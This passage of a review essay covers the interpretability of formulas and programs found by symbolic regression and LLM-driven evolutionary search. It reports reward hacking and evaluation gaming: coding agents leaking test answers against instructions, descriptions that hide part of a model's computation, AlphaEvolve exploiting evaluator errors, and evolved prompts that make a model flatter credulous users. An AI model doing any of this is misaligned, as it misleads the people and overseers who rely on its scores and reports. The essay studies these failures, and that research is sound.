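Two systems in that comparison, LLM-SR and DrSR, use a language model to write the form of the formula and an optimiser to set the constants. They scored 36 and 40 for closeness to the true formula and came well behind PySR on fit. But Zhang and colleagues ran them with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of what current language models can do.

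Comparing them fairly is difficult because a language model may simply have memorised Kepler's law. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, LLM-SRBench, designed to prevent this. Some of its problems rewrite known equations in unfamiliar forms, and others add invented terms to familiar ones. *Think like a Scientist* (2026) summarises earlier results on this benchmark, in which even the best methods recovered only a minority of the equations.

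Language models find better-fitting formulas when they can work with the data. *RISR* (2026) reports a test in which a language model proposed formulas without the system's other search steps and fitted only 7.75 per cent of tasks to within 1 per cent. SR-Scientist, an agent that can analyse the data with code, fitted 63.6 per cent of its problems to that tolerance with one model, and 35.7 per cent without the analysis tool.

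In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) went further and let agents design their own experiments between evaluations. On 12 problems from LLM-SRBench, their system recovered the true structure of more equations than PySR, LLM-SR or SR-Scientist, and more than an otherwise identical version that could not run experiments. The sample is small, but the comparison with that version is fairly convincing evidence that the experiments helped. On this evidence, the best LLM-based systems are now better than PySR at finding unfamiliar equations.

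### Ways a short formula can mislead

Researchers usually measure the interpretability of a formula by its size, which *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024) calls a vague notion. The same function can also be written as formulas of different sizes. The stopping-distance formula *v*(0.70 + 0.065*v*) has seven nodes. Multiplied out, it becomes 0.70*v* + 0.065*v* · *v*, which has nine. The longer version is easier to understand because its first term is the distance the car covers before the driver reacts and its second is the distance it covers while braking. A search that keeps the shortest formula will return the seven-node version. Software can't always put a function's formulas into one standard form. Imai Aldeia and colleagues counted nodes with almost no simplification because the usual tool for it is unreliable and can make formulas longer.

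Rewriting a formula also changes its constants. For example, the same stopping distance can be written as 0.065(*v* + 5.38)² − 1.88, apart from rounding. The 5.38 is a speed and the 1.88 is a distance, but both come from completing the square, and neither is the speed or distance of anything in particular. A user who saw only this version might waste a lot of time looking for a physical meaning in 5.38 metres per second.

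Nested functions make even short formulas hard to follow. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, give sin(tanh(*xy*)) as an example of a complex expression, though it has only five nodes, as many as *x* + *y* + 3. They also quote a published formula for the energy stored in a stretched material, which has 11 fitted constants and takes the logarithm of a product of exponential terms, each raised to its own power. PySR lets users forbid certain nestings, such as a sine inside a sine, but users have to think of them beforehand.

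Correlated variables cause a different problem, which shortening the formula won't fix. Suppose the stopping-distance data also include engine speed, and the driver stayed in top gear throughout. Engine speed is then proportional to road speed, so the search can use either one with the same accuracy and the same number of nodes. If it picks engine speed, the formula will predict the wrong distance when the driver brakes in third gear. The formula is still easy to read, and a reader may well conclude from it that engine speed affects braking.

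Repeated runs often return different formulas. Zhang and colleagues ran each method three times on each problem and scored how well the results agreed in accuracy and form. PySR scored 31 out of 100 on clean data and 6 after they added noise equal to 1 per cent of the spread in the training values. A problem scores zero unless at least two of the three formulas have the same form, so with slight noise PySR must have returned three different forms on the great majority of problems. A user who ran PySR once would see one readable formula and would not know that other runs could give different ones. Agreement does not prove that a formula is correct. JAXSR, the most consistent method with a score of 97, builds its formulas only from polynomial terms, and it fitted the data much less well than PySR.

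### From a formula to an explanation

Rowan and Doostan reviewed 16 works on discovering equations from data and found that all of them treated a compact formula as part of what makes a model interpretable. Only two also asked for a physical mechanism. To show the difference, Rowan and Doostan imagine fitting the bend *u* of a beam to the force *F* on its end:

*u* = *λ*₁*F* − *λ*₂*F*²

An engineer will recognise the first term as ordinary elasticity and the second as the beam getting stiffer as it bends. If *F* were instead the hours a student spends revising and *u* the student's exam result, the formula would be just as short, but nobody could say what the two terms stand for. The engineer understands the formula because they already know mechanics, and reading 0.70 as a reaction time also took prior knowledge. Rowan and Doostan therefore doubt that an automated discovery can be both new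 and interpretable.

The history of physics gives some grounds for more optimism. In 1900 Max Planck found a formula that fitted measurements of the radiation from a hot body, and Cranmer counts this as symbolic regression done by hand. Within weeks, Planck had derived the formula by assuming that matter exchanges energy with radiation in packets of size *hν*, where *ν* is the frequency and *h* is a constant. The assumption became one of the starting points of quantum mechanics, and *h*, at first just a number fitted to data, turned out to be a constant of nature. Kepler's third law likewise came decades before Newton's theory of gravity and helped lead Newton to it.

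It matters which formula the search finds, however. Planck's law is one of the two that PySR never recovered in Cranmer's tests. In the 2025 edition of SRBench, the formula listed for the same law has an *R*² of 1.00 and reads

0.023 log(√(*ν* + 0.38) − 0.04) − 0.31(*ν* + 0.3)/(*T* + 0.94) + 0.41

where *T* is the temperature, again in standardised units. It fits the data about as well as the true law, but nothing in it corresponds to *h*, and it is hard to see how anyone could have got from it to packets of energy.

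Defenders of symbolic regression can accept all this and still argue that a formula is worth having, because people can study its behaviour even if nobody knows where it came from. For example, the derivative of the stopping-distance formula is 0.70 + 0.13*v*, which is positive at every speed, so the predicted distance always increases with speed. People can also calculate that the formula never predicts more than 197.5 metres at speeds up to 50 metres per second. A simpler check rules out the rejected formula, 3.3*v* − 21.1, because it gives a negative distance below 6.4 metres per second.

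The same checks reveal the faults in both bad formulas from SRBench. Anyone who knows that tanh is bounded can see that the formula for the orbital period has a ceiling. The formula for Planck's law divides by *T* + 0.94, so it goes to infinity at a temperature 0.94 standard deviations below average. A reader couldn't see the same faults by inspecting a neural network that had them.

Checking units also helps, but it can miss errors because a fitted constant can take whatever units make the formula balance, as 0.090 does in 0.090*v* · *v*. Standardised variables have no units, so someone has to convert the formula back to the original variables before checking its units.

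Some searches build these checks in. *Auditable unit-aware thresholds in symbolic regression via logistic-gated operators* describes genetic programming that uses counterexamples to steer formulas towards properties the user specifies. It also describes exhaustive searches, which try every formula up to a given size. Unlike PySR, these can guarantee that no better formula exists within their limits.

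Bode's law passes every check of this kind. Eighteenth-century astronomers noticed that most planets' distances from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance, roughly follow 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^*n*, where *n* is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and 2 for Mars. The formula is short, always positive and always increasing. It also fit new data well. It gives 19.6 for Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781 and whose distance is 19.2. The sequence had a gap at 2.8, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres at 2.77. But there was no accepted explanation for the pattern, so nobody could say whether it should continue. The formula gives 38.8 for the next planet out, but Neptune, which astronomers found in 1846, is at 30.1.

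## Making readability part of the score

Size penalties don't guarantee readable programs, but a search could aim for readability instead if someone could measure it directly. Researchers have tried fitting a readability formula to survey answers, having a language model act as the reader, and limiting the search to instructions in plain English.

### A formula fitted to survey answers

For *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin and colleagues generated 1,000 random formulas from variables, constants, arithmetic, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. Each survey respondent answered eight multiple-choice questions. Four were about a formula's output, such as the approximate value of (5*x*₁ + 1)/cos(*x*₂ − 3.14) when *x*₁ is 8 and *x*₂ is 6.28. The other four were about how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it stays bounded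 or is undefined at some points. Respondents also rated their confidence in each answer. In about five weeks, 334 people gave 2,672 answers.

The group then sorted the formulas into types by counting four features, and dropped any type with fewer than ten answers. For each of the 73 types left, they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence. The linear model that best predicted the result, as a percentage, was

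readability = 79.1 − 0.2*ℓ* − 0.5*n*ₒ − 3.4*n*ₐ − 4.5*n*ₖ

where *ℓ* is the number of nodes, *n*ₒ is the number of operations, *n*ₐ is how many of those are not basic arithmetic, and *n*ₖ counts consecutive compositions of such operations, as when a sine is taken of a square root.

The model takes account of nesting, which a node count misses. It gives *x* + *y* + 3 a readability of 77.1 and the equally short sin(tanh(*xy*)) only 65.3, counting its nesting as one composition. It is still a rough guide, explaining about half of the variation in types left out of the fitting, with an average error of 26 per cent. It also subtracts the same amount for a sine as for a dilogarithm, which hardly anyone in the survey would have recognised. Multiplying by pscamillo's unexplained 0.9921 lowers the score by only 0.9 points, because the survey tested whether people could work with a formula, not whether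 they knew why it was right.

Virgolin and colleagues used the model as a second goal, alongside accuracy, in genetic programming. They compared this with minimising formula size on 13 datasets, with 50 runs each. On nine of the datasets, formulas near the accurate end of the Pareto front had significantly lower error on held-out data than those from the size-minimising search. They were often longer, but used fewer sines, logarithms and nested functions.

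However, the comparison is between formulas at the same relative position on each front, and these may not be equally readable. On the Airfoil dataset, the typical formula from the readability search had 13 nodes and lost 5.5 points under the fitted model, while the typical formula from the size search had five nodes and lost 2.3 points. So some of the extra accuracy came from accepting formulas that were harder to read by the group's own measure. The group attributes the gain mainly to diversity, since a measure with four ingredients lets more kinds of formula survive. They judged the evolved formulas "arguably more interpretable" by looking at them, and did not run a second survey to check.

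### Learning one person's preferences

People differ in which formulas they find easy to read. *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo et al., 2021) lets the user define readability while the search is running. The system shows the user two formulas from the current population, and the user clicks on the more interpretable one. A small neural network, which starts as an approximation of the survey model, learns from these clicks and supplies the readability score. To save the user's time, the system shows the formulas for which the network's estimates are most uncertain.

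Sixty-one engineering students used the system for about ten minutes at a time, on data about house prices and credit approval. Virgolin and colleagues then compared how the students' networks ranked some 9,000 formulas, using a measure of disagreement that is 0 for identical rankings and averages 1 for random ones. Two students' networks differed by 0.13 on average. A student's network differed by about 0.2 from the survey model and by about 0.25 from a ranking by formula size. Most students therefore had similar ideas of readability, though some pairs disagreed much more.

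At the end, the students chose between formulas from their own run and equally accurate ones from earlier runs, without knowing which was which. Among simpler formulas, the source made little difference to their choices. Among more complex ones, they favoured their own over those from a size-minimising search by about 20 per cent on house prices, but favoured the size-minimising search's formulas by about 7 per cent on credit approval. Virgolin and colleagues call the overall preference for personalised formulas marginal. The students didn't know what the variables meant, so they could only judge how the formulas looked.

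A follow-up, *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models* (Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues, 2024), found that participants who gave little feedback tended to prefer predefined formulas to the ones tailored to them. Nadizar and colleagues suggest collecting feedback for longer. That would help, but it would take more of people's time, and a search may evaluate thousands of programs.

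### A language model as the reader

Agentic-imodels avoids this problem by having GPT-4o read the printed description of each candidate and answer questions about it. Singh and colleagues wrote 200 of these tests, used 43 during the search, and held back 157. Across all the models, GPT-4o named the most important variable 97 per cent of the time, but it correctly predicted the output of a five-variable linear model with mixed signs only 27 per cent of the time.

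The agent also measured each model's prediction error on 65 datasets and recorded every idea and its results. Singh and colleagues ran the search nine times with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The runs produced 467 working models to compare with 16 existing ones.

The existing models traded accuracy against readability. TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, predicted best but passed only 17 per cent of the held-out tests. Ordinary linear regression passed 69 per cent but predicted poorly. One of the evolved models, HingeEBM, passed 71 per cent and predicted nearly as well as TabPFN. When the group tried the 103 models from one run on 16 new datasets, the evolved models still offered the best combinations of accuracy and test score.

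Some of the agents cheated. Several models, most of them from Codex at its highest effort setting, did well on the 43 tests used in the search but far worse on the held-out ones. The group read the code and found that these models often printed the answers to the test questions in their descriptions, which the agents' instructions had explicitly forbidden. Singh and colleagues suggest hiding the questions from the agent.

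The choice of reader also affected the results. GPT-5.4's scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.83, but GPT-5.4 was stricter. It tended to decline to answer when a description lacked the necessary information, while GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly. With GPT-5.4 as the reader during the search, the agent shifted from models like HingeEBM towards plainer linear models and small trees.

The group also checked whether the evolved models were useful. BLADE is a benchmark of 13 datasets, each with a research question and a reference analysis by experts. Four agents answered the questions, first with standard tools and then with a package of ten evolved models added. GPT-4o compared their analyses with the experts' and marked them out of 10:

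| Agent | Standard tools | With evolved models |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 4.36 | 7.52 |
| Copilot CLI (Sonnet 4.5) | 5.37 | 7.90 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 6.16 | 8.15 |
| Codex (GPT-5.3) | 8.09 | 8.73 |

The gains range from 8 to 73 per cent and are largest for the weakest agents. Pointing the agents to either of two existing packages of interpretable models, with the same wording, had little effect, which is good evidence that the evolved models themselves helped. The evidence that they led to correct conclusions is weaker, because a language model graded the work, and it graded for completeness and clarity as well as correctness.

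### The printed model and the hidden one

HingeEBM scores high on both goals by using two models. It first fits a piecewise-linear model, in which each variable's effect can change slope at a few points. If enough variation is left over, it fits a second model to the errors, an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a separate curve for each variable. The prediction is the sum of the two, but the printed description covers only the first model and simplifies it to a straight line.

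Singh and colleagues illustrate this with data from a known rule, *y* = 2*x*₀ + 0.5*x*₁ + *f*(*x*₂) plus noise, where *f*(*x*₂) is 1.5*x*₂ when *x*₂ is positive and 0.3*x*₂ otherwise. Rounded, HingeEBM prints

*y* = 1.97*x*₀ + 0.52*x*₁ + 1.54*x*₂ − 0.12

For *x*₂ = 2, with the other variables at zero, the printed equation gives 2.96 and the true rule gives 3.0. For *x*₂ = −2, the equation gives −3.2 and the rule gives −0.6. The better the hidden EBM works, the further the actual prediction is from what a reader would calculate. The group describes 1.54 as approximating the average effect of *x*₂, but it is the slope for positive values, and the average of the two slopes is 0.9. The heading, "Ridge Regression", is also wrong, because it names a standard type of linear model that HingeEBM doesn't use.

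So the description is not a faithful specification of what the model computes, though it can be a fair summary when the effects are close to linear. On a BLADE question about mortgage lending, HingeEBM's printed coefficients helped agents notice a small effect of gender that they had otherwise missed. But someone who has to predict what a safety tool will do on an unusual input needs the whole calculation, because the hidden part could matter most on such inputs.

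The evaluator favored this design because it measured readability on synthetic data, much of it generated from simple rules, and accuracy on real datasets. A model could therefore print a linear equation that was nearly right on the synthetic data and rely on its hidden part for the real data. HingeEBM's test score is almost the same as ordinary linear regression's, which is unsurprising because both print a linear equation. The score did not measure how well the printed equation matched the model's predictions on the real datasets.

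Other runs found the same trick independently. The model with the best held-out test score (80 per cent) among the ten that Singh and colleagues highlight prints a short formula, but it uses a large set of boosted trees to make predictions on batches of data.

One remedy is to score the accuracy of predictions computed from the printed text alone. HingeEBM would then lose the accuracy its second model adds unless it printed that model too. Language models' explanations of formulas can be fluent but misstate the formula, so *Evolving Explanations* (2026) applies a similar check by translating the explanation back into a formula and comparing that with the original.

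### Strategies in plain English

Reinforcement learning stores what a model learns from rewards in its weights, where people can't read it. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) instead improves a model by evolving its written instructions. One language model, the executor, attempts a batch of tasks using the current prompt. Another, the optimiser, reads the attempts and their rewards and writes a better prompt. GEPA keeps the best prompts and repeats the process, which makes it a form of LLM-driven evolution that evolves prompts instead of programs.

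Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used GEPA to study *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how someone calculates it. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, they built three settings with deliberately flawed rewards and looked at whether the evolved prompt would describe the exploit:

- In Hinted MMLU, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earned reward for following it.
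- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users brought mistaken or speculative ideas. The model earned reward for agreeing with users who had a history of trusting AI advice uncritically, but not for agreeing with sceptical ones.
- In Word Chain, the model linked words through common phrases, as in *rock*, *roll*, *dice*, and then criticised its own chain. The grader read the criticism, so admitting a flaw could cost reward.

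In all three settings, most of the prompts that produced frequent hacking also described it. One prompt for Targeted Sycophancy told the executor to search the user's history, classify the user as a "Skeptic" or a "Believer", and then debunk or validate the user's suspicion accordingly. The written reasoning of models that learned the same behaviour by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned the user's level of trust. The comparison favours prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks where a model can hack without reasoning about it first. In coding tasks, hacking usually takes planning, and the written reasoning often reveals it.

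A readable exploit is also easy to remove. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the hacking instructions from the prompts and keep the rest. Hacking generally fell, and performance on the intended task improved. Each run produces a single prompt, so a person could make these deletions by hand.

In two of the three settings, no evolved prompt earned as much reward as a model trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps because some strategies are hard to put into words. Showing the optimiser examples from such a model closed part of the gap. A prompt may also fail to mention a hack that the executor already uses. In an early version of Word Chain, the executor often left out the self-criticism without being told to, so Biddulph and Carroll had to reword the task before they could study the hack.

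The most worrying failure for anyone relying on the text was that, after the cleaning step, a few prompts still caused some hacking through instructions that looked harmless. One line in Hinted MMLU described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it copy the script's answer more often when the hint looked like a grading script. In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll expect that a careful person would notice such lines. Perhaps they would, but predicting a line's effect is harder than noticing that it is odd, because the effect depends on the executor's weights. A person can therefore read these prompts without being able to fully predict how the model will behave.

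The search that produces a prompt can also be hard to follow. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues started GEPA from a defective prompt for school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell from 23.81 to 13.50 per cent. They argue that how GEPA gets from one prompt to the next is still a black box, even though every prompt is text.

### Whether people can read what models can read

Singh and colleagues designed their models for AI agents and acknowledge that it is unclear how well their tests measure readability for people. The closest human evidence comes from *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). They gave explanations of a flower classifier to GPT-4o, a Mistral model and human participants, and asked each to predict the classifier's output and rate the explanation. They concluded that the language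 models were effective at giving subjective ratings but could not yet replace human judges. Both models are now old, and the task was a simple choice between two species of iris.

Other comparisons of human and model ratings vary a lot. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), 15 people used written descriptions of training objectives to score a model's responses. Their scores had a correlation of 0.497 with a language model's, so each accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), three language models rated the coherence and trustworthiness of explanations, and none of their ratings correlated significantly with those from a user study. One of the three also hardly agreed with the other two about trustworthiness.

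Agreement was much better in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), where evaluators picked out the one text that didn't belong with the others for a given feature of a sparse autoencoder. Across 56 features, the accuracy of four of the five language models correlated with a person's at 0.77 to 0.84. Two people's accuracy correlated at 0.87 on a smaller set. Agreement was probably higher partly because this task has a right answer.

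Judging whether an explanation is sound is harder. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), agents explained parts of neural networks and proposed ways to check their explanations. Human and language-model judges agreed only moderately on whether the proposed checks were sound (0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the human judges agreed less with each other on this than on other questions. The results in *From Residuals to Reasons* (2026) were somewhat more encouraging. Three language models could tell fluent formulas with the wrong biochemistry from genuinely interpretable ones, though they were no substitute for laboratory expertise.

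None of these studies tested whether people could follow a program that a search had optimised for a language model. Some programs are probably harder for a model to follow than for a person, and others easier. GPT-4o failed to work backwards from a target output to an input in a short linear equation, which many schoolchildren could do with a pencil. But a current model can keep track of hundreds of lines of code far more easily than a person can. As language models improve, they will pass more programs that people find unreadable, so a pass from a model will become weaker evidence that a person could understand the program. Anyone who wants a tool people can read will have to test it on people, at least at the end of the search.

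### How a search can exploit a readability score

Every readability score uses a simpler measure as a proxy for understanding, such as a count of operations or the share of questions answered correctly. A search for high scores can therefore find programs that score well but are hard to understand, even if the score matched understanding in the programs used to design it.

The survey model has an exploit of this kind that is simple enough to work out by hand. It gives sin(*x*) a readability of 74.8. For *x* between −1 and 1, the expression *x*(1 − *x* · *x*/6) is within about 1 per cent of sin(*x*), and it gets 75.3 because it uses only arithmetic. A search using this score would select the arithmetic version whenever the small loss of accuracy didn't matter. Most people who know any trigonometry would learn more from sin(*x*), because they would recognise that the quantity goes up and down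 in a regular cycle.

Using a language model as the reader blocks that exploit but allows others. The agents in Agentic-imodels printed test answers and left the hard part of a calculation out of the description. They may also have copied a familiar style. SmoothAdditiveGAM, another of the evolved models, also prints the heading "Ridge Regression", along with a setting for a method it doesn't use. This is probably because one of the existing models printed its results that way and GPT-4o read that format well.

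Training a network to be readable carries a related risk. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) built language models from parts meant to be legible and added a penalty to make each part a decisive detector, but the penalty could cause a collapse instead.

GEPA is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't score prompts for readability. The prompts are in English because a language model writes them, and a clear description of a strategy helps the executor carry it out. One commenter on the LessWrong post about *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* made this point, noting that the process rewards using the readable text accurately rather than evading it.

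A developer could easily lose that advantage by moving Biddulph and Carroll's cleaning step inside the loop, so that GEPA deleted any visible hacking instructions before calculating the reward. An openly worded exploit would then no longer raise the reward, but the line about the logic engine would survive the cleaning and still raise it. After enough rounds, the search could fill the prompt with lines like that one.

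## What language models evolve when they edit programs

GEPA evolves instructions in English, but most LLM-driven searches evolve code. A random mutation in genetic programming might replace the branch *x* + 3 with *y* × *x*, and nothing in the new program tells a reader what the branch is for. A language model has learned to program from code that people wrote for other people, so it names its variables, adds comments and uses familiar techniques. Here is one line from a search for the best way to spread points in a triangle, before and after an edit:

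```
before:  num_restarts = 35   # increased restarts to escape local minima
after:   num_restarts = 25   # balanced restarts and run length
```

Anyone who has written this kind of program can see that the line sets how many times the program restarts from a new random arrangement. Genetic programming would have produced the number without an explanation. The comments make the line easier to read, but it is less clear whether they give the real reason for choosing 25 over 35.

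### FunSearch and the cap set problem

People have sometimes learned new mathematics by reading evolved code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues described the FunSearch system in *Nature* in January 2024. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counts its results among the first that a language model helped to produce on open problems.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. In an *n*-dimensional grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, a cap set is a set of points with no three on a line. A line that leaves one side of the grid comes back in on the other. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512.

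People wrote most of the program that builds the cap set. It adds one point at a time, and FunSearch evolved only the function that decides which point to try next. The evolved functions were at most 10 to 20 lines long, so people could read them.

For large *n*, mathematicians assemble cap sets from smaller objects called admissible sets. While studying a program that generated an admissible set with 12 coordinates, the FunSearch team noticed that it treated the coordinates as four groups of three. Rotating the coordinates within any group left the set unchanged. The team built this symmetry into later searches, which left far fewer sets to consider and let the searches reach larger cases. This improved the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow from about 2.2180^*n* points to about 2.2202^*n*. The score did not measure symmetry, so the search would have continued in the same way if nobody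 had read the code.

### Constructions that people could extract from AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, can evolve whole files of several hundred lines. It works with stronger language models and needs thousands of samples from them, while FunSearch used millions from a small model. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known results for 23 problems, matched them for 36, and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert could have reached any one of these results in a few months. His team took a day or two for each, often in fields where they were not experts.

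For most problems, Georgiev and colleagues used what they call *search mode*, in which each evolved program is a search routine. The routine gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far, and is scored on the answer it finds. The final answer often comes from a chain of these routines, some good at large early improvements and others at fine adjustments. They found the routines hard to interpret, but the answer is an ordinary mathematical object, such as a set of points, that people can study without understanding the code that found it.

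In *generalizer mode*, the program must give an answer for a problem of any size, and its score is an average over many sizes. This is harder, but a program that works at every size can't just store good answers, so it is more likely to contain an idea that people can use.

The block-stacking problem, whose answer was already known, is a simple example. It asks how far a stack of *n* identical blocks can lean out over the edge of a table. AlphaEvolve saw only a scoring function. Within one or two rounds it had a correct program, which worked down from the top block and placed each block so that the ones above it balanced exactly on its edge. In the next round it rewrote the program using harmonic numbers, *H*ₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. Counting from zero at the bottom, block *k* sticks out by

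½(*H*ₙ − *H*ₙ₋ₖ₋₁) − 2*ε*

block widths, where *ε* is the evaluator's allowance for rounding errors. The first term is the textbook solution. With four blocks, it puts the top one 1.04 widths out, so that none of it is above the table. The second term has nothing to do with blocks. It is there because the evaluator rejects a stack that is exactly on the point of tipping. A reader who didn't know the evaluator might wonder what physical effect it stood for.

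Some of the new results were just as clear. In arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, a three-dimensional Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. For every prime that is one more than a multiple of four, AlphaEvolve found a set with *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8 points, which is 53 of the 125 points when *p* = 5. This slightly improves on the previous bound, and the set can be described in a couple of lines. In four dimensions, the team examined AlphaEvolve's construction and found that most of it matched a published one, although they had not explicitly given the system the paper containing it.

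Other results were useful after people had simplified them. For the related problem of Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve proposed a construction from complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse. The mathematicians replaced these with simpler surfaces, added some randomness, and improved on the best known result. In a problem about the information in sums of random variables, the evolved programs were obscure, but the probability distributions they produced looked like bell curves on a grid. This suggested a general construction, which Terence Tao, one of the four authors, turned into a theorem.

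The team also learned from results that contradicted their expectations. They thought they knew the full range of constants that make a certain inequality about polynomials true, and tried to confirm this with AlphaEvolve. The polynomials it found ruled out fewer constants than they expected. When the team inspected these polynomials, they realised they had overlooked a condition, that the roots must sum to zero. They conjectured two stronger inequalities, which another mathematician has since proved. Google DeepMind (2026) quotes Tao as saying that such quick tests greatly improve mathematicians' intuition and help them find rigorous proofs.

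### Results that stayed obscure

In search mode, AlphaEvolve improved several bounds with functions and other constructions that reveal little about why they work. In one problem, the goal is to find a function for which a certain combination of the function with itself resembles a flat block as closely as possible. Perfect resemblance would score 1, and the best earlier example scored 0.889. AlphaEvolve reached 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 steps, so irregular that Georgiev and colleagues found it difficult to plot. Anyone can calculate its score, so the bound is verified, but the function has no obvious pattern to generalise.

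Asking for readable code can worsen the results, as it did on the Kakeya needle problem. The task is to arrange *n* thin triangles, each pointing in a slightly different direction, so that together they cover as little area as possible. Uri Keich published a construction that does this using the binary digits of each triangle's number. In search mode, AlphaEvolve beat Keich's areas for particular values of *n* within an hour or two, but most of its arrangements were visibly irregular. The team then asked for short, human-readable programs that would work for any *n*. These did worse than Keich's construction when *n* was large, until the team suggested his construction as a starting point. AlphaEvolve then produced variations on it that also work when *n* is not a power of two.

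The team had some success in making programs clearer. When the task was to spread points over a sphere, programs often handled a few small cases one by one and then ran a long or obscure optimisation. Asking for shorter code or allowing less search time helped. For programs meant to generalise, showing AlphaEvolve the best solutions for small sizes only also helped. The team thinks less data encourages more fundamental ideas. But even a short program can be hard to analyse if it ends with a few steps of numerical optimisation, because its output depends on where those steps lead.

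AlphaEvolve also exploited flaws in the evaluators, which the team calls the "cheating phenomenon". An evaluator can't check that a function is positive everywhere, so it may check only a finite number of points and miss negative values between them. In the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited errors in the evaluator's numerical integration to get an impossibly high score. The team recommends allowing only functions made of steps of a fixed size. In another problem, they compared a fast, inexact evaluator with a slower one that used exact fractions. They noticed the integration exploit because the scores were impossible, but a smaller error in the same code might have been mistaken for a discovery.

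### What changed over 121 runs

People choose which successes to write about, so these cases can't establish what such searches usually do. EvoTrace, Pelleriti and colleagues' collection of search traces, is better evidence. Its 121 runs used four systems (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX) and five language models. The tasks were six mathematical problems in Python, such as packing circles, and ten C++ problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site.

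On the mathematical tasks, the best program at the end of a run was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.70 times as many numeric constants (both figures are medians). On the contest tasks, which began with much larger programs, neither the length nor the number of constants changed much.

Programs can grow many times over in a long run of genetic programming, so this growth is mild bloat, if it is bloat at all. Language models probably help by sometimes deleting code. The edit that changed `num_restarts` to 25 also removed the program's final phase, and the score went up. But the runs were short. The best program on a mathematical task was typically only six edits from the starting program. Six edits that each add 5 per cent are enough to make a program a third longer, and fifty would make it more than 11 times as long. Nobody knows whether growth would continue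 at that rate, and a line count doesn't measure how many lines affect the program's output.

Because the lineages are short, a reader can follow how a program came about by reading half a dozen edits instead of a hundred programs. A lineage may leave out some of a program's sources, though, because the language model's prompt often includes other programs, and its edits can draw on them.

Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model sort every edit into nine types, allowing more than one type per edit. The most common was hyperparameter tuning, which means changing numbers or settings without changing the algorithm. Other types were more likely to raise the score. Compared with other edits, the odds of an improvement were 1.55 times as high when an edit replaced a core part of the algorithm, 1.61 times as high when it made the program faster, and 3.58 times as high when it added or removed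 an external library. To check the labels, the first author sorted 200 edits without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets matched exactly on 74.5 per cent of them. Agreement was poor for external libraries, so the 3.58 figure is the least reliable of the three.

The searches also repeated themselves. About 30 per cent of the lines added were ones that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted. In one run, an edit changed a setting called `cooling_rate` from 0.99992 to 0.99988. Later edits restored the old line after four rounds, removed it after another four, and restored it again after another five. In 118 of the 121 runs, such repetition became more common as the run went on. According to the main text, the 30 per cent figure covers only exact copies, but according to an appendix it also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, comments or spacing, so the share of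 exact copies may be lower.

### Gains from tuned constants

If a score rises because an old algorithm was given better numbers, there is little new to explain. Pelleriti and colleagues used *Bayesian optimisation* to test how often this happens. This standard tuning method builds a statistical model of how the score depends on the settings and uses it to choose which settings to try next. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs and had a language model pick up to eight constants in each. The optimiser then changed only those constants, with 24 evaluations per program.

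Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. The group compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program from the end of the same run, and 13 matched or beat it. In one run on the problem of spreading points in a triangle, 100 rounds of evolution reached a score of 0.521, and tuning a program from the same run reached 0.886.

This suggests that on mathematical tasks, much of what the later rounds of evolution achieve is tuning. Evolution still contributed, because the tuned programs already contained whatever structure the earlier rounds had found. Someone who wants a program they can understand might do better to stop the search early, choose a program with a clear structure, and let a standard optimiser set the constants. The constants would be no easier to explain, but the reader would know which parts of the program came from tuning.

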